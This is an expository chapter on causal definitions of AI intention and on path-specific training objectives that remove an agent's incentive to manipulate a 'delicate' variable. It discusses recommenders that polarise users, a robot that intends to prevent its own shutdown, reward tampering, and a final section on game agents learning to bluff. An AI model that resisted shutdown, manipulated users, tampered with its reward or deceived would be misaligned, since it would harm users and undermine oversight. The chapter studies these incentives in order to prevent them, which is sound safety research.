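An agent can cause an outcome without intending it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by what would remove the agent's reason for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome too.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The insurance pays 10 and the garage was worth 4, so burning it gains him 6 and leaving it alone gains him 0. If he would get the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intends to collect the insurance. If the car would be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

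Lawyers call this *direct* intent. Some legal definitions also cover *indirect* intent, which includes side effects that the agent is almost certain to cause. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it intends the passengers' deaths only indirectly. Ward and colleagues leave out indirect intent, so an agent can still be responsible for an outcome that it didn't intend under their definition.

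Means to an end count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may first have to stop people from switching it off. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it could skip that step, so it intends to stay on.

What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill anyone by running over that pedestrian. Ward and colleagues therefore apply their main definition to a SCIM that represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

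### Guaranteeing an outcome in some settings only

The full definition applies to policies. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from a set of *reference policies*, which are the policies the agent could have followed instead. The analyst picks some outcomes to guarantee and checks whether

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with those outcomes as they would be under π].

The analyst guarantees an outcome with a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in chosen settings and keeps its usual equation in all others.

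- **What varies:** the policy, which changes from π to π̂, and every variable that the analyst hasn't guaranteed.
- **What stays fixed:** the guaranteed variables, at the values they would take under π in the chosen settings; the other equations; and the distribution over settings.

The set of guaranteed variables, and the set of settings for each, must also be *minimal*, meaning that the inequality would fail if we removed anything from either. An agent intends an outcome in a setting if that outcome and setting belong to at least one minimal set that satisfies the inequality.

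Ward and colleagues illustrate this with their own example of a recommender. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. The recommender knows each user's preference and can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch if the content matches their preference or is addictive, and the recommender gets 1 if they watch and 0 if not. Showing everyone addictive content and showing everyone what they prefer therefore both earn 1.

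Take the addictive policy as π and "always show comedy" as π̂:

| Users guaranteed to watch | Expected utility of "always show comedy" | As good as the addictive policy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | No |
| Those who prefer comedy | 0.5 | No |
| Those who prefer drama | 1 | Yes, and minimal |
| All | 1 | Yes, but not minimal |

When the addictive policy is compared with "always show comedy", the recommender intends drama lovers to watch but has no such intention for comedy lovers. Comedy lovers would have watched the comedy anyway, so their watching gives the recommender no reason to prefer addictive content. An analyst who fixed the outcome in every setting would get the bottom row and wrongly conclude that the recommender also intended comedy lovers to watch.

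Whether the addictive policy intends the user to watch depends on the reference policies. Compared with "always show drama", it intends watching only where the user prefers comedy. If the reference set also includes "always show comedy", it intends watching in every setting. If the only alternative is showing users what they prefer, it intends nothing, because that alternative already earns 1 without any guarantee. An analyst who left poor policies out of the reference set would therefore miss the intention.

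A recommender that manipulates users and one that gives them what they prefer both intend users to watch, for the same reason, so this intention does not distinguish manipulation from good service. To find out whether a recommender intends to make its users addicted, the analyst would need a node for addiction in the diagram.

### Several reasons at once

An agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 2, so she would still give. With two guaranteed, keeping it would be worth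 4, and she would no longer give.

Each pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, and each benefit belongs to a pair, so Alice intends all three. The mailing list doesn't belong to any minimal set, because removing it never affects the inequality.

Settings work the same way. The four-variable recommender shows everyone the polarising post, which gets 2 clicks on average, while the neutral post would get 0.6. Suppose its users are ten equally likely people, eight of whom arrive unpolarised. Guaranteeing that one of these eight ends up polarised adds 0.3 to the neutral post's average. Guaranteeing it for four gives 1.8 clicks, which is still below 2, and guaranteeing it for five gives 2.1. Any five of the eight therefore form a minimal set, so the recommender intends to polarise each of the eight. It doesn't intend the two who arrived polarised to end up that way.

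### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Ward and colleagues build on the definition of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In Ward and colleagues' restatement, an agent *intends to influence* a variable if an alternative policy would be just as good once that variable's values were guaranteed in every setting, perhaps along with those of other variables in a minimal set. This identifies the variables the agent cares about, but not which of their values it was aiming for.

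Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add two conditions to identify which value of the variable the agent intends. An agent *intends to bring about* a value if it intends to influence the variable, the value can occur under its policy, and no other value that can occur would be better for the agent.

Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be one the agent can't influence. Suppose a tenth of users fall asleep with the app running, whatever the recommender shows them. A sleeping user earns the recommender 2 because the app plays all night, while an awake user earns it 1 by watching and 0 otherwise. Under the addictive policy, awake users watch, so the possible results are 1 and 2, and 2 is better. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender then intends users to fall asleep, which it can't affect, and doesn't intend awake users to watch, even though it shows them addictive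 content to get them to watch.

Guaranteeing outcomes separately in each setting avoids this. The addictive policy now earns 1.1 on average, and "always show comedy" earns 0.65. Guaranteeing that awake drama lovers watch adds 0.45 to the comedy policy's average, which makes the two policies equal. Guaranteeing that sleeping users sleep adds nothing, so those settings never belong to a minimal set.

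### What intention implies

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof only requires comparing the outcome under the agent's policy with the outcome under the alternative policy. If the two are the same in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so that setting can't belong to a minimal set of settings in which the outcome is guaranteed.

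Under this definition, if the apprentice knows about the expert, he doesn't intend the death, although his shot causes it, because he knows the victim will die whatever he does. If he doesn't know about the expert, he does intend the death. The definition is less lenient than it sounds, because an apprentice who knew about the expert and cared only about the death would have no reason to prefer shooting. If he shoots because he gets paid only when his own bullet kills the victim, he intends his bullet to kill the victim. Still, a court might not accept that a gunman stops intending to kill when he learns he has a backup.

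Intention also has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome of a variable X only if a directed path leads from its decision through X to a utility node. If a diagram has such a path, the agent does intend an outcome of X for some equations and probabilities. So if the diagram matches the agent's beliefs, an analyst who has used the arrows to rule out a control incentive has also ruled out intention. Ward and colleagues prove this criterion only for models with one decision.

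When the path exists, the two tests can give different results. The four-variable recommender has a control incentive on users' annoyance because annoyance reduces its clicks. To test for intention, we guarantee that users are as annoyed by the neutral post as they would be by the polarising one. The neutral post's average then falls from 0.6 to −0.4, which makes it a worse alternative. Guaranteeing polarised opinions as well would make the neutral post as good as the polarising one, but guaranteeing the opinions alone is enough, so the recommender doesn't intend to annoy anyone.

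### Inferring intention from behaviour

Applying the definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility, which an outside observer rarely does. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version that drops the inequality. An agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome, and any others in a minimal set, are guaranteed in a minimal set of settings. The guarantee has to be a pre-policy intervention, since an agent that doesn't know about it has no reason to adapt.

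They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and chooses the policy in question over the alternative only when it is strictly better. The second condition matters when policies tie. For example, if every user is guaranteed to watch, all the recommender's policies earn 1, so it might keep showing addictive content. An observer would then see no change and wrongly conclude that it never intended users to watch.

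Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with *CoinRun*, a video game in which an agent has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers found that agents trained with the coin there ran to the end even when it was somewhere else. When they put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, which they take as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

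The experiments didn't test every minimal set, which would be infeasible, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. Both agents had also finished training and could see the screen. Like the mouse that can see the cheese, an agent can go somewhere new while following the same policy. The experiments therefore show which agent's decisions respond to the coin, but showing that a policy adapts would require retraining the agent with the coin guaranteed.

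### When a prompt changes more than the outcome

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They described a situation to it, then added that some outcome had already happened, and checked whether this meaningfully changed its reply.

In one case, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

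A third case shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4," it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user said they already knew how.

Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4, in which case it resembles Louis, who didn't know who the pedestrian was. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Under the second explanation, they leave open whether teaching the user was intentional.

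On either explanation, the added sentence wasn't a clean intervention on what the user knew, because it also affected the reply by naming the explosive. Woodward's conditions require an intervention to affect the result only through the variable under test. A third prompt could separate the two effects by having the user say "these are instructions for making C-4" without claiming to know them already. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal wouldn't be evidence about whether it intended to teach the user. The ambulance sentence needs a similar control, because it also makes the emergency sound more credible.

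These early demonstrations are based on a few conversations, and more recent work gives further reason for caution about edits to text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added one sentence to a model's unfinished reasoning about a grid task, stating that the model's second-favourite action was correct. In the 201 cases where the model had originally chosen a different action, the added sentence often changed its preferred action to the one named. The switch happened every time if the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95.

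The sentence changed nothing about the grid, so a change in behaviour after an edit needn't mean that the edit removed the model's reason for acting. The sentence did recommend a particular action, though, which is a stronger influence than a remark about an ambulance. The experiment also included a neutral sentence that named no action, a control that the GPT-4 demonstrations lacked.

Judging whether two free-form replies differ in a way that matters is a separate problem. Ward and colleagues counted any difference in meaning as a change of policy. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing the model only six actions and fixing the expected one in advance, without showing it to the model. Its tests check whether the model's action changes as expected when the decisive reason changes and stays the same when irrelevant details change.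 They don't guarantee an outcome, so they don't test intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, but an intention test could use the same format. In the translation case, the possible actions could be "translate" and "refuse", and the irrelevant change could be a sentence that names the explosive without saying what the user knows.

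## Training an agent with part of the world held at a baseline

Testing shows that the recommender gains by controlling its users' opinions. Designers can remove this gain by holding a variable fixed during training. They let the posts affect opinions as before, but reward the recommender as though opinions had developed without its influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general training method.

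### Delicate state

The usual way to prevent bad behaviour is to write a better reward function, which for the recommender would mean specifying which opinions users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues would rather leave the agent with no reason to influence such a variable. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

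A variable can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid an agent from pursuing a particular value, such as a higher market price for an asset. If the variable is the program that calculates the reward, an agent that alters the program may also remove the penalty for altering it. Designers may also want to divide responsibilities, as we do when we ask judges to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

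Leaving opinions out of the reward isn't enough, since the recommender polarises users even though its designers reward it only for clicks.

### Scoring a post against a default

Let Z be the delicate variable and d₀ a *default action*. The *path-specific objective* gives an action d the score

score(d) = E[U(D = d, Z = Z(D = d₀))].

This is a nested counterfactual. (Farquhar and colleagues define the objective as an effect, which subtracts the expected utility of the default. This subtracts the same amount from every action's score, so it doesn't change which is best.)

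- **What varies:** the action, and all its effects that don't pass through Z.
- **What stays fixed:** Z, at its value under the default action; the setting; the equations; and the policy for any later decisions, which the designers impute.

In the recommender, Z is the later opinion O, and the neutral post is a natural default. Under that default, O equals B, so the neutral post scores 0.6 and the polarising one scores −0.4, the same as when designers reward the clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

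A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) describes a site that suggests five posts in turn to a user, who leaves after not clicking on one. Users click on a cat post half the time and on a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who opens a panda post will then click on every later panda post. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. If we hold the user's opinion of pandas at its original value, the panda posts get only 0.66, so the system chooses cats.

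An agent trained this way doesn't try to keep the delicate variable constant. If users' opinions were softening on their own, an agent told to prevent change might try to harden them again, but the path-specific objective doesn't reward that.

### Three kinds of baseline

Designers must estimate how the delicate variable would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

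- A *policy baseline* simulates the whole system under a default policy that the designers trust.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate variable tends to change by itself.
- A *fixed-state baseline* keeps the variable at its recorded starting value.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. A state baseline requires knowing how the variable behaves naturally, and a fixed-state baseline works only if the variable would change little.

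An invented example shows how each can mislead. A recommender can show a sports clip, which gets one click from any user, or a political debate, which gets two clicks from a polarised user and none from anyone else. The debate also polarises everyone who sees it. During an election, engineers record that 70% of users are polarised. If users see only sports clips, that figure will fall to 20% by the time they click.

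| Baseline | Users assumed polarised | Score of the debate | Score of the clip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: always show the clip | 20% | 0.4 | 1 | Clip |
| Policy: always show the debate | 100% | 2 | 1 | Debate |
| State: rule learned from users who saw few debates | 30% | 0.6 | 1 | Clip |
| State: rule learned from an older recommender's users, who saw many | 80% | 1.6 | 1 | Debate |
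| Fixed state: opinions during the election | 70% | 1.4 | 1 | Debate |

The bad policy baseline and the bad state baseline both count polarisation that a recommender caused as natural. The fixed-state baseline is wrong because it holds opinions constant, when they would have changed even without the recommender. In all three cases the recommender shows the debate and polarises everyone, even though it has no incentive to control opinions.

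Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, criticise judging a system by a person's initial preferences. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories makes him a believer who wants more, and he recovers if the system does nothing. If engineers record his preferences before he has seen any, the system will leave him alone. But if they record his preferences when he already believes the theories, the best policy is to keep showing them to him indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

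Judging each action by Bob's preferences at the time is no better. The system scores −100 for the first conspiracy theory and +100 for each later one, so over three or more steps it gains by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Every objective either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that inaction was the only optimal choice in many situations.

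### Why the baseline must not depend on the action

If the baseline depends on the action being scored, the control incentive returns. In the extreme case, engineers measure opinions after the post and use the result as the baseline. The polarising post then scores 2 again, because scoring against that baseline gives the ordinary reward.

The dependence can be less obvious. Take the recommender that serves each user on two days, with the user's opinion carrying over. Suppose engineers record opinions each morning, hold them at that value for the day, and reward the first day's post with the sum of both days' scores:

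| Posts on days one and two | Opinions recorded each morning | Opinions recorded on the first morning only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Polarising, neutral | −0.4 + 3 = 2.6 | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 |

If the baseline is a new record of opinions taken each morning, the recommender polarises everyone on day one to get a better baseline for day two. To score a post correctly, engineers must hold all later opinions at values that don't depend on that post. They can still use the second morning's record to score the second day's post, because that post can't affect the record.

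Farquhar and colleagues add that the baseline shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is currently learning. Otherwise the objective changes whenever the policy does, and the standard proofs that training settles on an optimal policy no longer apply.

### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier safety proposals amount to holding a delicate variable at a baseline. Two of them use a fixed state as the baseline. The *frozen preference model* of Everitt and colleagues learns a person's preferences once and rewards the agent using that copy, and *current reward function optimisation* does the same with a reward function that the agent might otherwise alter.

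Everitt and Hutter's group proposed *counterfactual reward*, which uses a policy baseline. Suppose an agent learns its goal from a supervisor's answers and could influence those answers. The designers work out what the supervisor would have said if the agent had followed a default policy, and reward the agent according to that. A related proposal by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues uses what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The counterfactual-reward analysis assumes that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world, whereas Farquhar and colleagues allow a delicate variable to do so.

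Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval* for agents that might corrupt the feedback they receive. The agent takes one action, but the supervisor gives feedback on a second action, drawn separately from the same policy. Suppose the supervisor would score work as 1 and tampering as 0, but whenever the agent tampers, the system records a 10 instead of the supervisor's score. The agent currently works half the time and tampers the other half.

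| Action being scored | Ordinary feedback | Feedback on a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Tamper | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Tampering now inflates the scores of both actions equally, so work gets the higher score. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a policy baseline with the agent's own policy as the default. The baseline doesn't depend on the action being scored, but it changes as the agent learns.

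Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried to weaken the incentive by moving a population of recommenders between separate groups of users at each step, so that a recommender wouldn't immediately benefit from changing its current users. But the recommenders return to the same groups every so often, so some of the incentive remains.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path or a short one, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river, and the agent can push them in. The person's position is the delicate variable.

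| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues calculate a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which leaves this agent with −1.

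If the designers use a fixed-state baseline with the person on the path, the agent gains nothing by barging, because the short path still counts as blocked afterwards. It takes the long path and gets 1 on both measures.

To test whether such an agent can adapt, Farquhar and colleagues made it take a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally barges the person into the river by accident. The person's position recorded before the agent's next decision is then "in the river", so the agent takes the short path. It averages 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the corrected one. An agent that always avoided the short path would do worse on the corrected reward, because it would incur the penalty for the accident without collecting the ice cream.

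However, the baseline has to be right. If the designers take their default policy from records of the ordinary agent, their baseline puts the person in the river, so the short path scores 10 and the long path scores 1. The agent heads for the short path, finds the person in the way, and gets nothing. It will keep trying for as long as the designers use this baseline. It doesn't barge the person, because it gets no credit for moving someone the baseline already puts in the river. The mistake makes the agent useless here, but it would be dangerous if, say, a vehicle on the short path could run the person over.

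### The recommendation simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks chose articles and got a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and so used the service more often. All users became more interested in the types of article they saw. Every so often, the program replaced the worst networks with copies of the best.

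Users' interests were the delicate variable. Their loyalty was not, since the designers saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good recommendations. The researchers changed the score that decided which networks to copy, so that it held interests at a baseline. They tried all three kinds:

- **Policy:** the interests that users would have developed if the system had chosen articles at random.
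- **State:** a rule under which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with them at each step.
- **Fixed state:** the users' interests at the start.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed at a similar rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

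Moving networks between groups of users, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed, reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and drift rose above its level under ordinary training.

Users' interests drifted under every method, including one that picked articles at random. The simulation was built so that users always become more interested in what they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often. The experiment therefore shows that the objective can remove one source of drift among simulated users, but not how much drift would remain among real ones.

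### Side effects and stability

An agent may have no incentive to control a variable and still change it greatly. Suppose polarising posts attract users instead of putting them off, so that U = 3O + D. With the neutral post as the default, that post scores 0.6 and the polarising post scores 1.6. The recommender shows everyone the polarising post because of the extra click it brings directly, and polarises them all as a side effect.

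Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. Removing the incentive makes such a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to affect it badly.

They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which is easy to take apart by pressing the right spots but withstands random fumbling. They also give the example of a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete them.

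The earlier proposals also depend on stability, and Farquhar and colleagues say previous work had not acknowledged this dependence. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter many competing influences. But they concede that stability is a matter of degree and is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it. The assumption would need strong evidence for a recommender that chooses most of what a person reads.

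*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the term *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether as a means to its goal or only as a side effect. The recommender whose polarising posts are attractive to users still has an impact incentive on opinions after its designers have removed its instrumental incentive to influence them.

### When another variable carries the same information

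Armstrong and Gorman argue that holding one variable at a baseline may not even remove the manipulation it was meant to prevent. They imagine a game company whose system chooses an opponent for each new player. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace will overrate maces and buy one, but will also learn from the match how to use a mace. The designers want to ignore the change in how the player ranks weapons but count the change in what the player knows.

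Suppose a sword costs 5 and a mace costs 8. The system has data on only the top two rows:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Swords | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Maces | Favours maces | 8 |
| Mace | Maces | Original | Unknown |

To score the mace-wielding opponent, the system must fill in the bottom row. If it has learned that purchases depend on ranking, it will predict 5 and have no reason to choose that opponent. If it has learned that they depend on knowledge, it will predict 8 and choose that opponent every time. Both models fit the data perfectly. In the second case, knowledge acts as a proxy for ranking, even though the designers have held ranking fixed.

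More data might include a few players in the bottom row, but they would be unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on what this artist did.

Replying below the post, one of the researchers who defined the incentives agreed that side effects remain possible, which is why they added the word "instrumental" to the name. The response was that the danger is greater than side effects alone, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

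Another commenter suggested holding the player's knowledge at a baseline too. This works in the example, but each additional variable held this way makes the system less able to increase purchases. The same commenter doubted that a real recommender could estimate someone's original opinions from past clicks, since earlier recommendations may have influenced those clicks.

### What experiments cannot settle

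Even with unlimited experiments, engineers may be unable to work out a path-specific score. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the exact condition for models that follow the same rules about exogenous variables as a SCIM. Suppose we want the effect of D on U along some paths and have blocked the others. Experiments can't determine it if and only if there is a variable W, other than D, such that:

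- an unblocked path leads from D to W;
- an unblocked path leads from W to U;
- a blocked path also leads from W to U.

W is called a *recanting witness* because along one path it has to take the value it would have if the action had been taken, and along another the value it would have if the action had not been taken.

Farquhar and colleagues reverse this theorem's condition when they cite it, writing that experiments cannot identify the effect if and only if there is *no* such variable. The "no" is evidently a slip, because they then point to such a variable in their own diagram as an example.

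The four-variable recommender has no recanting witness. In principle, engineers could show neutral posts and find that 20% of users end up polarised. They could then set users' opinions directly while showing the polarising post, and get 2 clicks from polarised users and −1 from the others. The score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. (Nobody can set real users' opinions this way, but the theorem assumes that experimenters can set any variable.)

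Over several steps, the rest of the world is often a recanting witness. For example, a post may affect how long a user stays on the site. A longer stay brings more clicks, which the designers want to count, but it may also harden the user's opinion, which they want to ignore.

The following example adapts the models that Avin and colleagues use in their proof. Users who stay become polarised, and those who leave don't. A user clicks once if they stay and are polarised, and the polarising post brings another half a click from everyone. There are three equally common kinds of user, and two models of how they behave:

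| Kind of user | Model A: after neutral post | Model A: after polarising post | Model B: after neutral post | Model B: after polarising post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | Stays | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |
| 3 | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

In both models, two thirds of users stay after the neutral post and one third stay after the polarising post. No experiment can tell the models apart, because none can show both posts to the same user under the same conditions.

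When the neutral post is the default, it scores 0.67 in both models. The polarising post's score depends on the share of users who stay after it and would also have been polarised after the neutral one. Model A has no such users, so the score is 0.5. In model B they make up a third of users, so the score is 0.83. Whether the recommender should show the polarising post therefore depends on this share, which experiments can't reveal.

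A medical example from Avin and colleagues shows how the structure of the diagram determines whether experiments can identify a path-specific effect. The drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness if we ask how AZT would affect survival with antibiotic use unchanged. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so we can answer the same question about painkillers from experiments. Avin and colleagues also note that in linear models, path-specific effects can be identifiable even when a recanting witness is present.

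*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids nested counterfactuals and is limited to questions that future randomised trials could test. The theory is closely tied to the older approach except when there is a recanting witness, so it doesn't give engineers a way to measure the score in those cases.

Like a SCIM, a simulation avoids the problem to the extent that engineers can trust it. Farquhar and colleagues add that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The agent may still choose badly, like the one that kept trying the blocked path.

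### A later test on deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who is strong with probability 0.9 either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice, but not the player's strength, and then decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

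The opponent attacks only players who retreat. A player that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while one that retreats when weak averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Ordinary training therefore produces a player that bluffs when weak. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent's decision during training, the player learned only from the reward for suitable actions and became honest.

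In the other game, the player knows a number from 0 to 2, and an opponent has to guess it after seeing the player's signal. The player usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. It can earn reward only by influencing the guess, so with that influence removed, every policy was equally good and the player learned nothing. Informing and deceiving both work through the arrow from the signal to the guess, so removing the arrow prevents both.

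Sahbane and colleagues got better results with *shielding*. Their program checks each improved policy for deception and keeps the previous policy if the new one fails. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But the check goes through every possible setting, and the method has to start from a safe policy. The researchers also held the opponent's policy fixed throughout, so the games don't show what would happen if the opponent learned to distrust the signals.
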